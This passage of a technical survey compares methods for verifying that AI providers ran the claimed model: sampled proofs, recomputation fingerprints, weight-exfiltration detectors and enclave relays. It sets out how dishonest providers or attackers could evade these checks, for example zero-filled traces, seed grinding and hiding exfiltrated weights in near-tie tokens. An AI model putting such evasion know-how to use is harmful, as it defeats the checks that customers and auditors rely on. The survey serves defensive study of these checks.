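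The proof has to allow for rounding. For each sampled block, it recalculates the output from the inputs the server recorded for that block, then checks that the server's output is close enough. Since each check starts from those recorded inputs, rounding errors from earlier blocks don't build up.

Song calculates the tolerance from the size of the terms, using published error limits for each operation, because a fixed percentage of the result would not work. Suppose a block adds 1,000 and −999, and each term carries a rounding error of up to 0.4%, which is typical of the 16-bit format many servers use. The exact answer is 1, but an honest result could be off by almost 8. The provider commits to the error limits in advance and can't loosen them for a response that fails.

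The blocks also have to be small. When Song tried to check whole layers of Qwen3-0.6B, a model with about 600 million weights, the guaranteed error limits grew at every step inside the layer. The final tolerance was typically about 10⁸⁷ times the size of the change the layer makes to its input, so any output would have passed. FlashProve-Next therefore checks each matrix product separately.

In tests on two small models, none of 392,928 honest blocks exceeded its tolerance. Later tests on five models, the largest with 30 billion weights, covered 1.85 million blocks with no false rejections. But an honest provider can fail the check if its software rounds more coarsely than the provider promised. With the default settings of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, 2,268 of 3,024 results from two types of matrix product exceeded the tolerance, by as much as 31 times. Changing the settings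 to avoid this slowed a Qwen3-0.6B server by 1.2% to 2.7%.

Setting a tolerance for each block does not always limit the error of the whole network. Lim and Yong cite a construction by Zamir in which small deviations at each layer, each acceptable by itself, together steer the final result. An auditor would have less reason to worry about this if the weights were public and widely used than if the provider had designed them in secret.

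### A loophole involving zeros

Sampling can also fail when a block passes its check even though the provider did no useful work on it. Song simulated a provider that skipped half the layers of Qwen3-0.6B and recorded zeros as the inputs to the skipped matrix products. Zero multiplied by any weight is zero, so the recorded outputs of zero were correct. The provider avoided 38% of the computation, but only 0.011% of the total computation counted as wrong.

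Song's fix is to also check the pieces of the computation that fed into each sampled piece, up to three levels back. If any of them is wrong, the sampled piece counts as wrong too. Song reports the share of the computing work that counts as wrong after this change as 98.7% in the results table but 38% in the text. If the 38% figure is right, it is below the 50% threshold and the formal guarantee would not apply, but a provider would still need around 2⁷² attempts to get past 105 draws.

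### Measured costs

| Model and number of samples | Total proving time | Proof size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, 315 samples | 3,878 seconds | 150 MB | 12.0 seconds |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 153 samples with an outside seed | 570 seconds | 8 MiB | 10.8 seconds |
| Qwen3-4B, 6 samples | 273 seconds | 8 MiB | 7.2 seconds |

The first row comes from a consumer graphics card and the others from a larger workstation card with improved software, so the number of samples accounts for only part of the difference. The 315-sample proof covered 152 tokens in total, including the prompts and hidden reasoning, and went back only one level instead of three. The six-sample proof shows that the software can handle a model with 4 billion weights, but six samples are far too few for the guarantee.

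In a separate test on Qwen3-0.6B, the verifier accepted an honest proof and rejected all 13 dishonest ones. These included proofs for altered weights, skipped layers, a shortened context and a changed reply.

Sampling has not yet made proofs fast. FlashProve-Next's 570-second proof took about 103 times as long as generating the response. FlashProve's ratio was 72, although it proves every step of a much larger model. The comparison probably makes FlashProve-Next look better than it should, because its baseline is generating one response at a time, which uses a GPU inefficiently, while FlashProve's is a batch of requests. So far, FlashProve-Next's main advantage is that providers can keep serving their ordinary floating-point models. Recording the trace reduced overall throughput by 1% to 13% in tests on Qwen3-4B. Song suggests proving no more than 1% of responses.

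Song also used Lean to check much of the mathematics, including the sample counts. This work does not show that the program that builds the proofs correctly implements the abstract protocol.

### Cheating below the thresholds

Song's guarantee doesn't cover responses in which less than half of each pool is wrong. According to the paper, a provider could skip just under half of the work, or replace just under half of the generated tokens, on every response and still be accepted. This understates the strength of the actual check, which rejects a proof if any sampled item is wrong. A provider with 49% of a pool wrong would need about 2¹⁰² attempts to draw a sample with no wrong items. With 10% wrong it would need about 64,000, and with 1% wrong, about three. An attempt can require only choosing a new random salt and hashing again, so in practice the check stops being effective somewhere well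 below the 50% threshold, depending on how many hashes the provider is willing to compute.

Suppose the coding agent's model writes a 200-token reply and the provider changes the one token that turns `requests` into `reqeusts`. The 105 draws from the token pool would include that token about 41% of the time, so a provider that can retry would need fewer than two attempts on average to get a sample that misses it. With an outside seed and a single permitted attempt, there are only 51 draws from the pool, and the chance of detection is about 23%.

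Song describes several other kinds of cheating that FlashProve-Next does not try to prevent:

- The provider contributes a random value to the choice of tokens. It can try many values and keep the one that leads to the reply it prefers.
- In long texts, a provider could skip the earlier words that matter least to each new token. If it could predict them perfectly, it could save 33% to 37% of the computation at 32,768 tokens without exceeding any tolerance. This figure is an upper limit, because a real provider would have to guess.
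- A provider could replace the model's internal record of the prompt with zeros after the first few layers. In an 80-layer model, Song estimates that this could save about 70% of the work of reading the prompt while only about 4% of the cost counted as wrong. A clean sample would then take about 70 attempts.

Nobody has measured how badly the last method would damage the replies. Song considers it too exotic to be worth preventing, since it only makes sense as an attack on this particular proof system. That reasoning may hold for a provider trying to save money, but an auditor investigating a deliberate attack could not dismiss the method so easily.

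### Proving selected chunks of a 70-billion-weight model

Lim and Yong use much larger blocks, which they call chunks. The provider commits to the weights and to every value that passes between chunks. It then proves that it computed a random selection of chunks correctly, plus the first and last, which connect the trace to the request and the response. The verifier doesn't need the weights, but the proofs are not zero-knowledge and could leak information about the weights.

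On TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, the cost depended on the number of chunks as follows:

| Chunks proved | Time to commit and prove | Proof size | Chance of finding one bad chunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 47 (first and last only) | 62.5 seconds | 75.5 KiB | 0% |
| 7 of 47 | 276.8 seconds | 1.77 MiB | 11.1% |
| 12 of 47 | 324.7 seconds | 5.08 MiB | 22.2% |
| All 47 | 1,256.1 seconds | 25.98 MiB | 100% |

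The last column assumes that the bad chunk is not the first or last, since the provider always has to prove those.

They also ran Llama-2-70B once. The integer version of the model took 13.5 hours to produce a trace with room for only eight tokens. Committing to the trace and proving five of its 163 chunks then took 1,259 seconds, and checking the 4.34 MiB proof took 46.3 seconds. The run shows that the system can handle a model of this size, but it doesn't show that anyone could use the system to serve customers.

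Only three of the five chunks were random, drawn from 161 candidates, so the chance of finding a single bad chunk among those candidates was 3/161, or 1.9%. To change the package name in the install command, the provider could invent an input that makes the last chunk produce the wrong name, then compute that chunk honestly. The required proof of the last chunk would succeed, and only the chunk before it would be wrong.

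Repeated audits are more likely to catch a provider that keeps cheating. If each independent audit has a 1.9% chance of catching the same fault, 37 audits have a 50% chance of catching it at least once, and 160 have a 95% chance. Alternatively, a large enough penalty could deter a provider that cares only about money. Lim and Yong calculate that the penalty would have to exceed 53.7 times the gain from cheating if the auditor checked every request, or 537 times if it checked one in ten.

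The system can save time by combining several requests into one proof, because most of the proving work comes from the weights and not from the length of the text. Proving 12 short TinyLlama requests together took 181.9 seconds, while proving them separately would take an estimated 1,188 seconds. But all 12 share one random sample, so they count as one audit.

The proofs again apply to an integer surrogate, whose top-ranked token matched that of the floating-point TinyLlama at about 85% of positions. Both researchers work for TrueOpen, which funded the research and plans to use the protocol in a commercial network.

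### Following one path through the network

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) replaces cryptographic proofs of the arithmetic with random checks. The provider commits to the weights in advance and to the trace of each response. The verifier picks one number in the output at random, asks for all the previous-layer values and weights used to compute it, and repeats that calculation. It then picks one of those earlier values at random and does the same, layer by layer, until it reaches the input.

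They first considered checking isolated values, but found that two models often behave almost identically in their early layers and differ mainly in the later ones. A path passes through every layer, so it always includes the later layers, where a difference is most likely to appear.

The security argument depends on trace separation, the assumption that if two models give clearly different outputs for the same request, their internal values must also differ substantially. If this holds, a test that reliably detects such differences can detect a substituted model. In a comparison of the chat version of Llama-2-7B with its base version on 25 pieces of text, the average difference rose from 0.013 in the first block of layers to 0.267 in the last, on a scale that depends on the model's own values. This supports the assumption for one pair of models, but a provider might use a closer substitute,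 such as a lightly quantised copy.

They also tried to forge traces. In one experiment, they used an optimisation method to search for internal values that would make a false trace of Llama-2-7B look correct. None of about 3.5 million tested paths came close. They do not claim to have ruled out other attacks.

Committing to the trace took 5.8 milliseconds, and verifying a 3.4 MB proof took 12.44 milliseconds. On the same computer, zkLLM took 388.3 seconds to prove a response from the same model. The verifier stores only a commitment to the weights, but each proof reveals some of the weights and internal values, so the method does not suit a provider that wants to keep its model secret.

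The method is also very unlikely to detect a single change. If a provider falsifies one of the *N* values in a layer, a random path passes through that value with a probability of at most 1/*N*, or 0.024% for a layer with 4,096 values. Anchuri and colleagues leave protection against arbitrary changes to a language model's output as an open problem.

### Choosing the layers that matter most

*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) lets the verifier concentrate on the layers that most affect the output instead of sampling the whole model uniformly. The provider commits to the model's internal values with polynomials, which keep the proofs for individual values short. The verifier ranks the layers using statistics of their published weights, then asks the provider to open values from the layers it selects.

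For a LLaMA 2 model, this added 0.97% to the provider's running time, and verification took 0.12% as long as running the model. Baser and colleagues report up to 48% better robustness against targeted attacks than the best earlier method, which required the verifier to have a powerful GPU.

The overhead is low because the guarantee is weaker. Opening a value proves that the provider committed to it earlier, but not that the claimed model produced it. A provider could run another model, commit to that model's values and open them all correctly. The scheme also needs a trusted party to generate its public parameters and discard the secret used to create them, since anyone who kept the secret could forge openings.

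### Auditing a fraction of the requests

Whereas the methods above sample parts of one response, *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) samples whole requests. The auditor sends requests that look like any other customer's and identifies itself only after receiving the responses. The provider then has to prove how it produced them. By then, it has already committed to the scores (logits) used to choose each token, and it committed to the full-precision weights before the service began.

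The proof establishes how far the server's scores are from those of the full-precision model when both models are made to follow the same sequence of tokens, and the scores need not be equal. Rounding produces small differences with a stable pattern, while a smaller model or a cruder number format produces larger ones. The auditor collects these distances over many requests and compares their distribution with the one an honest server should produce.

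Guo and colleagues assume that a dishonest provider cheats on at least 10% of requests. Suppose the test is so weak that it recognises only 1% of the dishonest responses and never accuses an honest provider. Each audit then succeeds with a probability of 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. The number of audits needed for a 95% chance of detection is

*N* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.001) ≈ 3,000

A large service might handle billions of requests a day, so the overhead of 3,000 proofs would be negligible. The changes to the serving software reduced throughput by about 1%.

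The method can also detect inflated bills. Many providers charge for reasoning tokens that the customer never sees. Guo and colleagues treat invented tokens as extra steps that the claimed model did not take, so the same test can detect them.

Like the statistical tests of a model's outputs, this method fails if the provider can recognise the auditor's requests. The result also describes only the service as a whole. In the example with a 1% recognition rate, a clean result would be almost no evidence that the response containing the install command was unaltered.

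| Design | What the provider commits to | What it opens or proves | Who needs the weights | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song | Weights, settings and the values entering and leaving each block | 315 or 153 samples, in zero knowledge | Provider | 570 to 3,878 seconds per proof for a 0.6-billion-weight model |
| Lim and Yong | Weights and the values between chunks | Random chunks, plus the first and last | Provider | 1,259 seconds for 5 of 163 chunks of a 70-billion-weight model, after 13.5 hours of integer inference |
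| Anchuri and colleagues | Weights and internal values | The values and weights along a random path | Provider; the verifier sees those on the path | 5.8 milliseconds to commit, 12.44 to check |
| Baser and colleagues | Internal values | Values from selected layers | Provider; the weights are public | 0.97% extra time for the provider |
| Guo and colleagues | Weights and token scores | Distance from the full-precision scores, for audited requests | Provider | About 1% of throughput |

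### Checking one disputed response

Under Lim and Yong's design, an auditor who suspects a particular response can ask the provider to prove every chunk instead of a random sample, using the commitments the provider made at the time. In the TinyLlama test, this full proof takes about 4.5 times as much work as proving seven chunks. The provider can prove samples routinely and produce a full proof only in a dispute.

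The provider must still have the trace. FlashProve-Next recorded about 0.82 MB per token for Qwen3-0.6B, so a 25,000-token request from the coding agent would produce roughly 20 GB, even with such a small model. Successive requests in an agent's session repeat most of the earlier text, and storing the repeated parts only once reduced the volume by a factor of 10.5 in a 20-turn test. The provider could instead delete the trace and run the model again when the auditor asks, but floating-point results can change slightly between runs, so the new trace might not match the old commitment.

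## Recomputing a response and comparing

The simplest way to check a response is to run the same model on the same input again and compare the results. This requires no cryptographic proof, and some versions need no change to the provider's software. However, an honest provider often can't reproduce its own response exactly, so a difference does not prove cheating.

### How rounding changes the text

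Because floating-point arithmetic rounds after every step, the order of additions can change a total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and −100:

- (100 + 0.4) − 100 gives 0, because 100.4 rounds to 100.
- (100 − 100) + 0.4 gives 0.4.

Now suppose the total is a model's score for the word "approve", and the score for "deny" is 0.2. The model answers "deny" with the first order and "approve" with the second. Real rounding errors are usually much smaller than the gaps between scores, so they change the choice only when two tokens are nearly tied. But a long response contains many near ties, and once one token differs, the model continues from a different text. Thinking Machines Lab, cited in *DiFR*, gave a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights the same prompt 1,000 times, always taking the top-scoring token, and got 80 different responses.

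A GPU splits a long sum among many processing units and combines the partial totals. How it splits the sum depends on the type of GPU, the software version, the number of GPUs sharing the model and the batch size. The batch size is the number of requests the server processes together, so it changes with how busy the service is. In a mixture-of-experts model, a tiny difference can also send a token to a different expert.

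A checker can score the provider's response in a single pass, as FlashProve does for stored replies, to avoid comparing two diverging texts. Scoring also takes less computing time, because GPUs typically process a known text three to five times faster than they generate a new one, according to *DiFR*.

### Fingerprints with a tolerance

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares values from the last hidden states, the numbers inside the model from which it computes its token scores. For every 32 tokens of the response, the provider stores a fingerprint of the 128 largest values. The checker later runs the model over the same text and compares its own values with the fingerprint. The method uses the largest values because rounding affects them less than small ones, which often result from two nearly equal numbers cancelling, as in the example above.

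Storing 128 values with their positions would take 768 bytes, so the provider instead stores a polynomial that passes through all the points. For two values, 5 at position 2 and 7 at position 3, the polynomial would be 1 + 2*X*. The checker plugs in the positions of its own largest values and sees whether the polynomial gives matching numbers, so the provider doesn't need to store the positions. This takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, compared with 262 KB for the full hidden states of an 8-billion-weight Llama model.

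TOPLOC compares each number's exponent, which gives its scale, and its mantissa, which gives its digits. It does not compare ordinary hashes because the smallest rounding difference would change a hash completely. The checker rejects a fingerprint if more than 90 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the mantissas of values whose exponents match differ by a mean of more than 10 steps or a median of more than 8. In honest 16-bit runs, at most 28 exponents differed and the largest mean mantissa difference was 6.3 steps.

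Ong and colleagues tested substitution among four models with 2,000 prompts. The check accepted every genuine response and rejected every response from the wrong model. It also caught every hidden system prompt they tried, including one promoting a vitamin supplement and one praising tacos. Generating and checking responses with different GPUs or attention software caused no false rejections. However, the margin was small for 8-bit arithmetic, and *DiFR* reports that TOPLOC's fixed threshold fails to detect quantisation.

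A more basic weakness is that the fingerprint shows only that the claimed model processed the text, not that it generated the text. As Ong and colleagues acknowledge, a provider could generate the response with a small model, run the large model over it once and store a valid fingerprint. In the running example, a provider could change `requests` to `reqeusts` and compute the fingerprint from the altered command.

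### Fixing the seed

To check who wrote the text, the checker has to know which token the model should have chosen. This requires the seed, a starting number from which software generates a repeatable sequence of "random" numbers. Many serving programs choose each token by giving every candidate *i* the value

*z*ᵢ = *ℓ*ᵢ + *T* × *g*ᵢ

and taking the largest. Here *ℓ*ᵢ is the model's score (logit), *T* is the temperature, which controls how random the text is, and *g*ᵢ is a random number derived from the seed.

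*DiFR* introduces a check called Token-DiFR, in which the checker regenerates the same random numbers and measures how far the total for the provider's token falls below the highest total. Suppose the temperature is 1, "approve" has a score of 2.0 and a random number of 0.3, and "deny" has a score of 1.5 and a random number of 1.2. The totals are 2.3 for "approve" and 2.7 for "deny", so the model should have answered "deny". The shortfall is 0 if the provider returned "deny" and 0.4 if it returned "approve". Rounding could explain a small shortfall but probably not a large one. The checker caps extreme values and averages the shortfalls over many tokens.

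The researchers tested three models with 8 to 30 billion weights, collecting about a million tokens for each of nine configurations per model. Some configurations were honest but used different GPUs or software, while others had a deliberate fault. In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. Token-DiFR distinguished honest models from 4-bit models almost perfectly with 300 tokens. Detecting 8-bit storage of the model's working memory took roughly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

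The researchers adjusted a quantised model's temperature until its text was as probable, on average, as the original's. This defeated a test based on probabilities alone, but Token-DiFR still detected the change. Token-DiFR performed worst on Qwen3-30B-A3B when the test had to accept several types of GPU as honest. The usual average then failed to detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. It also missed a bug that picked one of the top two tokens at random 1% of the time, although giving more weight to rare large shortfalls restored good performance.

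Like FlashProve-Next, Token-DiFR can't detect a provider that tries many random seeds and keeps the output it prefers, unless the seed comes from a client nonce, as in Sable. The provider would need about 100 attempts to get a word that the model writes 1% of the time, but far more to get a misspelled package name that the model almost never writes.

A second method in the paper, Activation-DiFR, doesn't need the seed. The provider sends a compressed copy of the model's internal values, made with a random projection that roughly preserves distances. The method can identify a 4-bit model from two tokens and needs 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC. It can't show that the model wrote the text either.

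### Judging single tokens

Providers can use the same scoring to monitor their own servers. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, consider an attacker who controls a server and smuggles out the model's weights by encoding them in the wording of its responses. In their design, a separate system logs every prompt, response and seed, and an isolated verification server rechecks a secret random sample.

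The verification server estimates how likely each token was to win, given the seed and a small amount of numerical noise. If it would accept the tokens in a set *A*ₜ at position *t*, an attacker who wants to avoid detection can convey at most

Σ log₂ |*A*ₜ| bits

in the response. One acceptable token conveys nothing, and a choice of two conveys one bit. In the experiments, about 2% of positions left a real choice. If each of those had two acceptable tokens, a 1,000-token response could carry at most 20 bits. With no check, a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens would allow about 17,000.

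For Qwen3-30B-A3B, Rinberg and colleagues calculate that the check leaves an attacker less than 0.5% of the original capacity. Stealing a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. The paper gives the false-alarm rate as below 1% in one place and 0.01% in another. An attacker could look for prompts that create more near ties than the 500 ordinary chat prompts in the test.

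An alarm triggered by a single token works badly in practice. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, replayed honest responses from four models and found mismatches at only 0.4% to 1.75% of tokens, but between 41% and 87% of responses contained at least one. They then applied the earlier classifier to simulated streams of 250 responses and raised an alarm at the first token it labelled dangerous. The alarm flagged over 98% of the honest streams. It flagged none of the streams from an attacker who did not know the seed, because that attacker used only tokens the model ranked highly.

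Their alternative accumulates evidence over whole responses. It starts at 1 and multiplies by

1 + *λ*(*A* − *q*)

after each response, where *A* is 1 if the response contains a mismatch too wide to be a near tie and 0 otherwise, *q* is an upper estimate of how often honest responses do so, and *λ* is the size of the bet. With *q* = 0.1 and *λ* = 5, a suspicious response multiplies the evidence by 5.5 and a clean one halves it. Honest traffic leaves it unchanged on average, since 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1. Four suspicious responses in a row would raise it to 915, well above the alarm level of 200.

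The full method averages seven such counts, each with a different definition of "too wide". It keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1%, as long as honest traffic still resembles the traffic used for calibration. It detected every simulated stream from the attacker without the seed, after a median of 6 to 14 responses. An attacker who knew the seed could hide in near ties, and on Qwen3-30B-A3B the method never detected this attack, even at the highest rate tested.

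For an auditor with one disputed command, the size of the mismatch matters most. In honest runs, Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues found mismatches at roughly 10% to 40% of the closest ties but at fewer than 0.1% of positions with the widest margins. The swap from `requests` to `reqeusts` would probably be at one of the wide-margin positions. It would be strong but not conclusive evidence of a change, because Rinberg and colleagues found that about 0.1% of correctly chosen tokens in one model received the worst possible score. If such errors were independent, a 200-token response would contain at least one about 18% of the time.

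### Reproducing every bit

The checker would not need a tolerance if it could repeat the provider's rounding errors. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, finds that this is usually possible on NVIDIA GPUs with ordinary serving software. Repeated runs gave identical values when the following stayed the same:

- the GPU type;
- the weights, in the number format the server uses;
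- the software versions;
- the way the model is divided among GPUs;
- the batch size at each step.

Only the batch size changes while the service is running, and recording it takes one integer per step. If the server batches requests it is reading with requests it is answering, the record must also include each request's length. The checker doesn't need to see the text of other customers' requests, because it didn't affect the result.

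The only unpredictable results came from some software for 4-bit and similar integer formats. This software lets parallel units add to the same total in whatever order they finish. Kimi-K2-Thinking was affected, and the results from one version of Qwen3-8B became repeatable after a change of software.

The checker doesn't need the same GPU. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates the rounding of several NVIDIA GPUs. For one attention block of Qwen3-4B processing 4,000 tokens, all 71 million values the program computed matched the GPU's exactly. The program does not yet handle mixture-of-experts models or certain proprietary routines that newer GPUs sometimes use for short texts.

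With exact results, the provider can store an ordinary hash of one late internal value, and the check becomes pass or fail. Cankaya estimates that, for a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, rechecking 3,200 responses a day would take about three large server processors if the responses and their prompts average 6,000 tokens together. Imitating the GPU's rounding would take at least ten times as many processors. If the provider misreported 0.1% of its responses, a random sample of 3,200 would have a 96% chance of including at least one misreported response. Comparing hashes checks the model's internal numbers, so the checker still needs the seed and sampling settings to confirm the choice of tokens.

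Another approach is to make the order of additions independent of the batch size. According to Cankaya, an early version from Thinking Machines Lab reduced throughput by about 20%, while DeepSeek reports minimal overhead for the software behind its V4 models. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) includes a library, RepOps, that fixes the order of additions across different types of GPU. RepOps slowed large matrix products by less than 30% and a Llama model with one billion weights by about 60%.

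### Comparing two providers

A client without the hardware to rerun the model can send the same task to two providers. If they disagree, Verde identifies which one is wrong without repeating the whole computation. Each provider sends a list of hashes covering the inputs and outputs of every operation. Suppose the lists match through operation 411, but at operation 412 the providers report the same input and different outputs. A referee, who can be the client, recomputes only operation 412 and rejects any provider whose output is wrong.

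The client gets the correct result if at least one provider is honest. If both return the same false answer, there is no dispute and the client accepts it. Verde also depends on exact reproducibility, because otherwise two honest providers could disagree. Arun and colleagues describe the protocol mainly for training but say it also works for inference. With two providers and a 60% slowdown, the total computing time would be about 3.2 times that of an ordinary run. That is far less than a full cryptographic proof requires but too much for routine requests.

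*VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a small committee of verifiers drawn at random from a network of computers. Each verifier reruns the model over the finished text, with a tolerance for rounding differences. A verifier might skip this work and approve everything, since most responses are honestly produced. To discourage this, each verifier must commit to the internal values from its own run before seeing the provider's, then open randomly chosen entries. Verifiers that can't do so lose a deposit.

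The paper puts the overhead of checking at about 1% of inference and reports a measured average of 0.78%. But in its timing table, the overhead is 2.6% for a 7-billion-weight model with a 512-token prompt and a 128-token response, where the verifiers' pass took 33 milliseconds and inference took 1,278. The saving also shrinks for long prompts, because the provider, like the verifiers, only has to read the prompt. Suppose the coding agent sends 25,000 tokens and receives 200, and writing a token takes five times as much GPU time as reading one. The provider's work then equals reading 26,000 tokens, while each verifier reads 25,200, so each check takes about 97% as much GPU time as the original run.

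VeriLLM assumes that most verifiers in the whole network are honest, but a small committee can still have a dishonest majority. If 40% of the network is dishonest, about 35% of three-member committees will have one. A provider that a committee rejects can ask for a second, larger committee, and pays for it if the rejection stands. Wang and colleagues also argue that a single honest verifier can expose a false result. But if the rest of the committee disagrees, that verifier would have to produce a zero-knowledge proof to convince others, with the overhead described earlier.

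### Clients that can't run the model

In *SVIP* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024), a trusted platform trains a small test for the claimed model, so the client doesn't need the weights. The provider runs the model on the prompt and returns about 4 KB of compressed internal values. The client runs a small network that predicts a label from these values, then compares the prediction with a label it computes from the prompt and a secret. The network predicts well only from the claimed model's values. The secret prevents the provider from working out the right label and inventing values to match it. Without the secret, this attack succeeded 99.9% of the time.

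SVIP wrongly flagged honest providers on 3.0% to 4.4% of queries and accepted a smaller substitute model on at most 2.4%. Checking took less than 0.01 seconds. Combining about 30 queries makes the result much more reliable if the provider behaves the same way each time. A provider can try to cheat by training an adapter that makes a small model's values resemble the large one's. Against two of the models tested, this attack needed at least 400 to 800 examples under the same secret to succeed half the time, so the platform has to replace the secrets regularly.

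But the returned values depend only on the prompt. A provider could run the claimed model on the prompt, pass the test, and still use a smaller model to write the response. The auditor therefore learns nothing about the install command from this method.

*Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) divides the work between two servers. Unlike in Verde, both servers may be dishonest, as long as they do not collude. Neither server learns the client's query, and the client checks the result using information that the model's owner publishes with the weights. A client can run Llama-2-70B this way with 179 MB of local storage instead of 140 GB. The protocol is 11 to 14 times faster than SIGMA, an earlier system for private inference, and adds no work for the servers beyond running the model.

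*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) adds a check to private inference. The client hides three test tokens at random positions in its encrypted prompt and compares the model's scores for them with values computed in advance by a trusted party. The test tokens can't affect the rest of the prompt. Scores from the unaltered model differed from the stored ones by at most 10.9 in total, while even a single step of further training changed them by at least 471. For a 100-token prompt, a provider has about a one in 177,000 chance of guessing all three positions. It could skip one token at random and still pass 97% of the time, but would save very little work.

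### What the checker needs

| Method | Model weights | Text | Seed | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOPLOC | Yes | Prompt and response | No | The provider's fingerprints |
| Token-DiFR | Yes | Prompt and response | Yes, unless the temperature is zero | Honest runs for calibration |
| Bit-exact recomputation | Yes | Prompt and response | To check the choice of tokens | GPU type, software versions, division among GPUs, batch sizes |
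| SVIP | No | Prompt | No | A secret and small networks from a trusted platform |

Anyone with suitable hardware can use Token-DiFR on an open model today by sending requests at temperature zero. The researchers tested several companies' hosted versions of Llama 3.1 8B this way. Most users of closed models can't use it. They don't have the weights, they may not see the full prompt because the provider adds its own instructions, and they often can't learn the seed.

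An auditor with privileged access could have all three while the weights stay at the provider's site, by working on an isolated machine there. Rinberg and colleagues assume that the verification server and the logs are trustworthy, which is reasonable for a provider checking its own servers. An outside auditor has to confirm both, by checking that the weights on the machine match the commitment the provider published before the run, and that the prompt, response and seed match a record the provider signed at the time.

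To check the install command, the auditor would run the model once over the whole request and response, which are too long for FlashProve. If the signed response contains `reqeusts` where the model strongly preferred `requests`, someone most likely changed the command before the provider signed it. If the model itself preferred `reqeusts`, the auditor should look for the cause in the prompt, including any instructions the relay added.

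## Running the relay or the model in attested hardware

Checking a response by recomputing it requires a copy of the model's weights, and proving that it was computed correctly takes far more computing time than producing it. Attested hardware avoids both requirements. The relay or the provider runs its program in an enclave, a region of a processor that isolates code and data from the machine's operator. The hardware then signs an attestation, a statement that identifies the program running there.

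The processor encrypts the enclave's memory and keeps out all other software on the machine, including the hypervisor, which divides a server into virtual machines. It also turns off the debugging tools that would let an operator watch or change the program. Early enclaves had little memory and needed specially written software. Newer designs protect a whole virtual machine, so ordinary server programs can run in them, as MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* explains. The main designs of this kind are Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP.

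### Checking an enclave before sending anything

Suppose the relay in the running example moves its forwarding code into an enclave, following AEGIS, the design that Xie and colleagues published in June 2026. The developer installs a small program called a sidecar beside the coding agent. The sidecar checks the enclave before it sends the first request:

1. The operator loads the program into the enclave, and the hardware hashes the loaded code. This hash is the measurement, *m*.
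2. The sidecar sends the enclave a fresh nonce, *n*.
3. The enclave gives the hardware the nonce and a hash of the certificate for its own end of the TLS connection. The hardware signs these together with *m*, using a key that traces back to the platform's maker.
4. The sidecar checks the signature and confirms that debugging is off. It then compares *m* with the value it expects, *n* with the nonce it sent, and the certificate hash with the certificate on its open connection.
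5. If everything matches, the sidecar sends the request over that connection. Otherwise it sends nothing.

Without the nonce, the operator could switch to a malicious program and replay an old attestation. If the certificate hash were missing, the operator could forward a attestation from an enclave running the expected program while terminating the agent's TLS connection in ordinary software that reads everything.

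The client also needs to check the relay before sending its request. Some existing relays with enclaves allow this check only afterward, when a dishonest relay has already read any passwords in the request.

### What a measurement identifies

A measurement identifies code but does not show that the code is good. If the relay's program changes `requests` to `reqeusts` in one install command out of a thousand, the hardware will measure and sign that program like any other. The expected measurement therefore has to come from code that somebody has examined.

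The operator could publish clean source code but load a program built from something else. A customer can detect this if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always produces exactly the same bytes. The customer builds the program from the published source, hashes it and compares the result with the measurement. Ordinary builds often are not reproducible because they include details such as the time of the build.

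*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a report by Pattern Labs and Anthropic on running AI models in enclaves, points out that every stage of the build has to be reproducible. The stages are usually compiling the program, putting it in a container with the files it needs, and packaging the container for the enclave. If the build isn't reproducible, customers can use analysis tools to compare the program with its source, or rely on a build that an outside party has checked.

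A reproducible build can still contain a backdoor. If a compromised compiler adds malicious code, everyone who uses that compiler will get the same compromised program and the same hash. Old versions can also be a risk, because the hardware will still sign attestations for a faulty version after the operator fixes the security hole. Clients therefore have to stop accepting the old version's measurement.

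### What AEGIS puts in the enclave

AEGIS puts only the code that handles message text in the enclave. Putting the whole relay there would also protect the messages, but customers would then have to examine a large program that changes often.

| Part | Where it runs | What it can read |
|---|---|---|
| Sidecar | Customer's machine | Everything |
| Forwarding code and list of permitted destinations | Enclave | Everything |
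| Customer accounts, choice of provider account, billing | Operator's ordinary server | Account keys, token counts, and the size and timing of messages |

For each request, the ordinary server chooses a provider and supplies the account key. It can only name a destination from the list inside the enclave, so it can't redirect the text to an address of its own. The list had three destinations in the tested version.

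Xie and colleagues call their guarantee faithful relay. The provider receives exactly the request the client sent, and the client accepts only the response the provider returned. The operator can make a request fail, but it can't get an altered response accepted. The protection covers each piece of a streamed response as it arrives, so the agent doesn't have to wait for a final signature, as it does in AEX. If the operator cuts the stream short, the client can tell from the missing end marker that the response is incomplete.

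AEGIS needs no cooperation from the provider, which is its main advantage over signed responses. It does need the relay operator to adopt it, and a dishonest operator has no reason to do so unless customers insist on an attested relay. The relay also cannot translate between providers' formats, because the enclave forwards every byte of the message unchanged.

### Tests of AEGIS

Xie and colleagues built AEGIS on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and tested it against the four attacks from the relay survey: rewriting a command, swapping a package, attacking only under set conditions and copying secrets. All four worked against an ordinary relay and failed against AEGIS, as the design predicts, because the operator never has the readable text. They also modelled the connection procedure in ProVerif, a program that analyses security protocols, and confirmed that each check was necessary by removing the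 checks one at a time.

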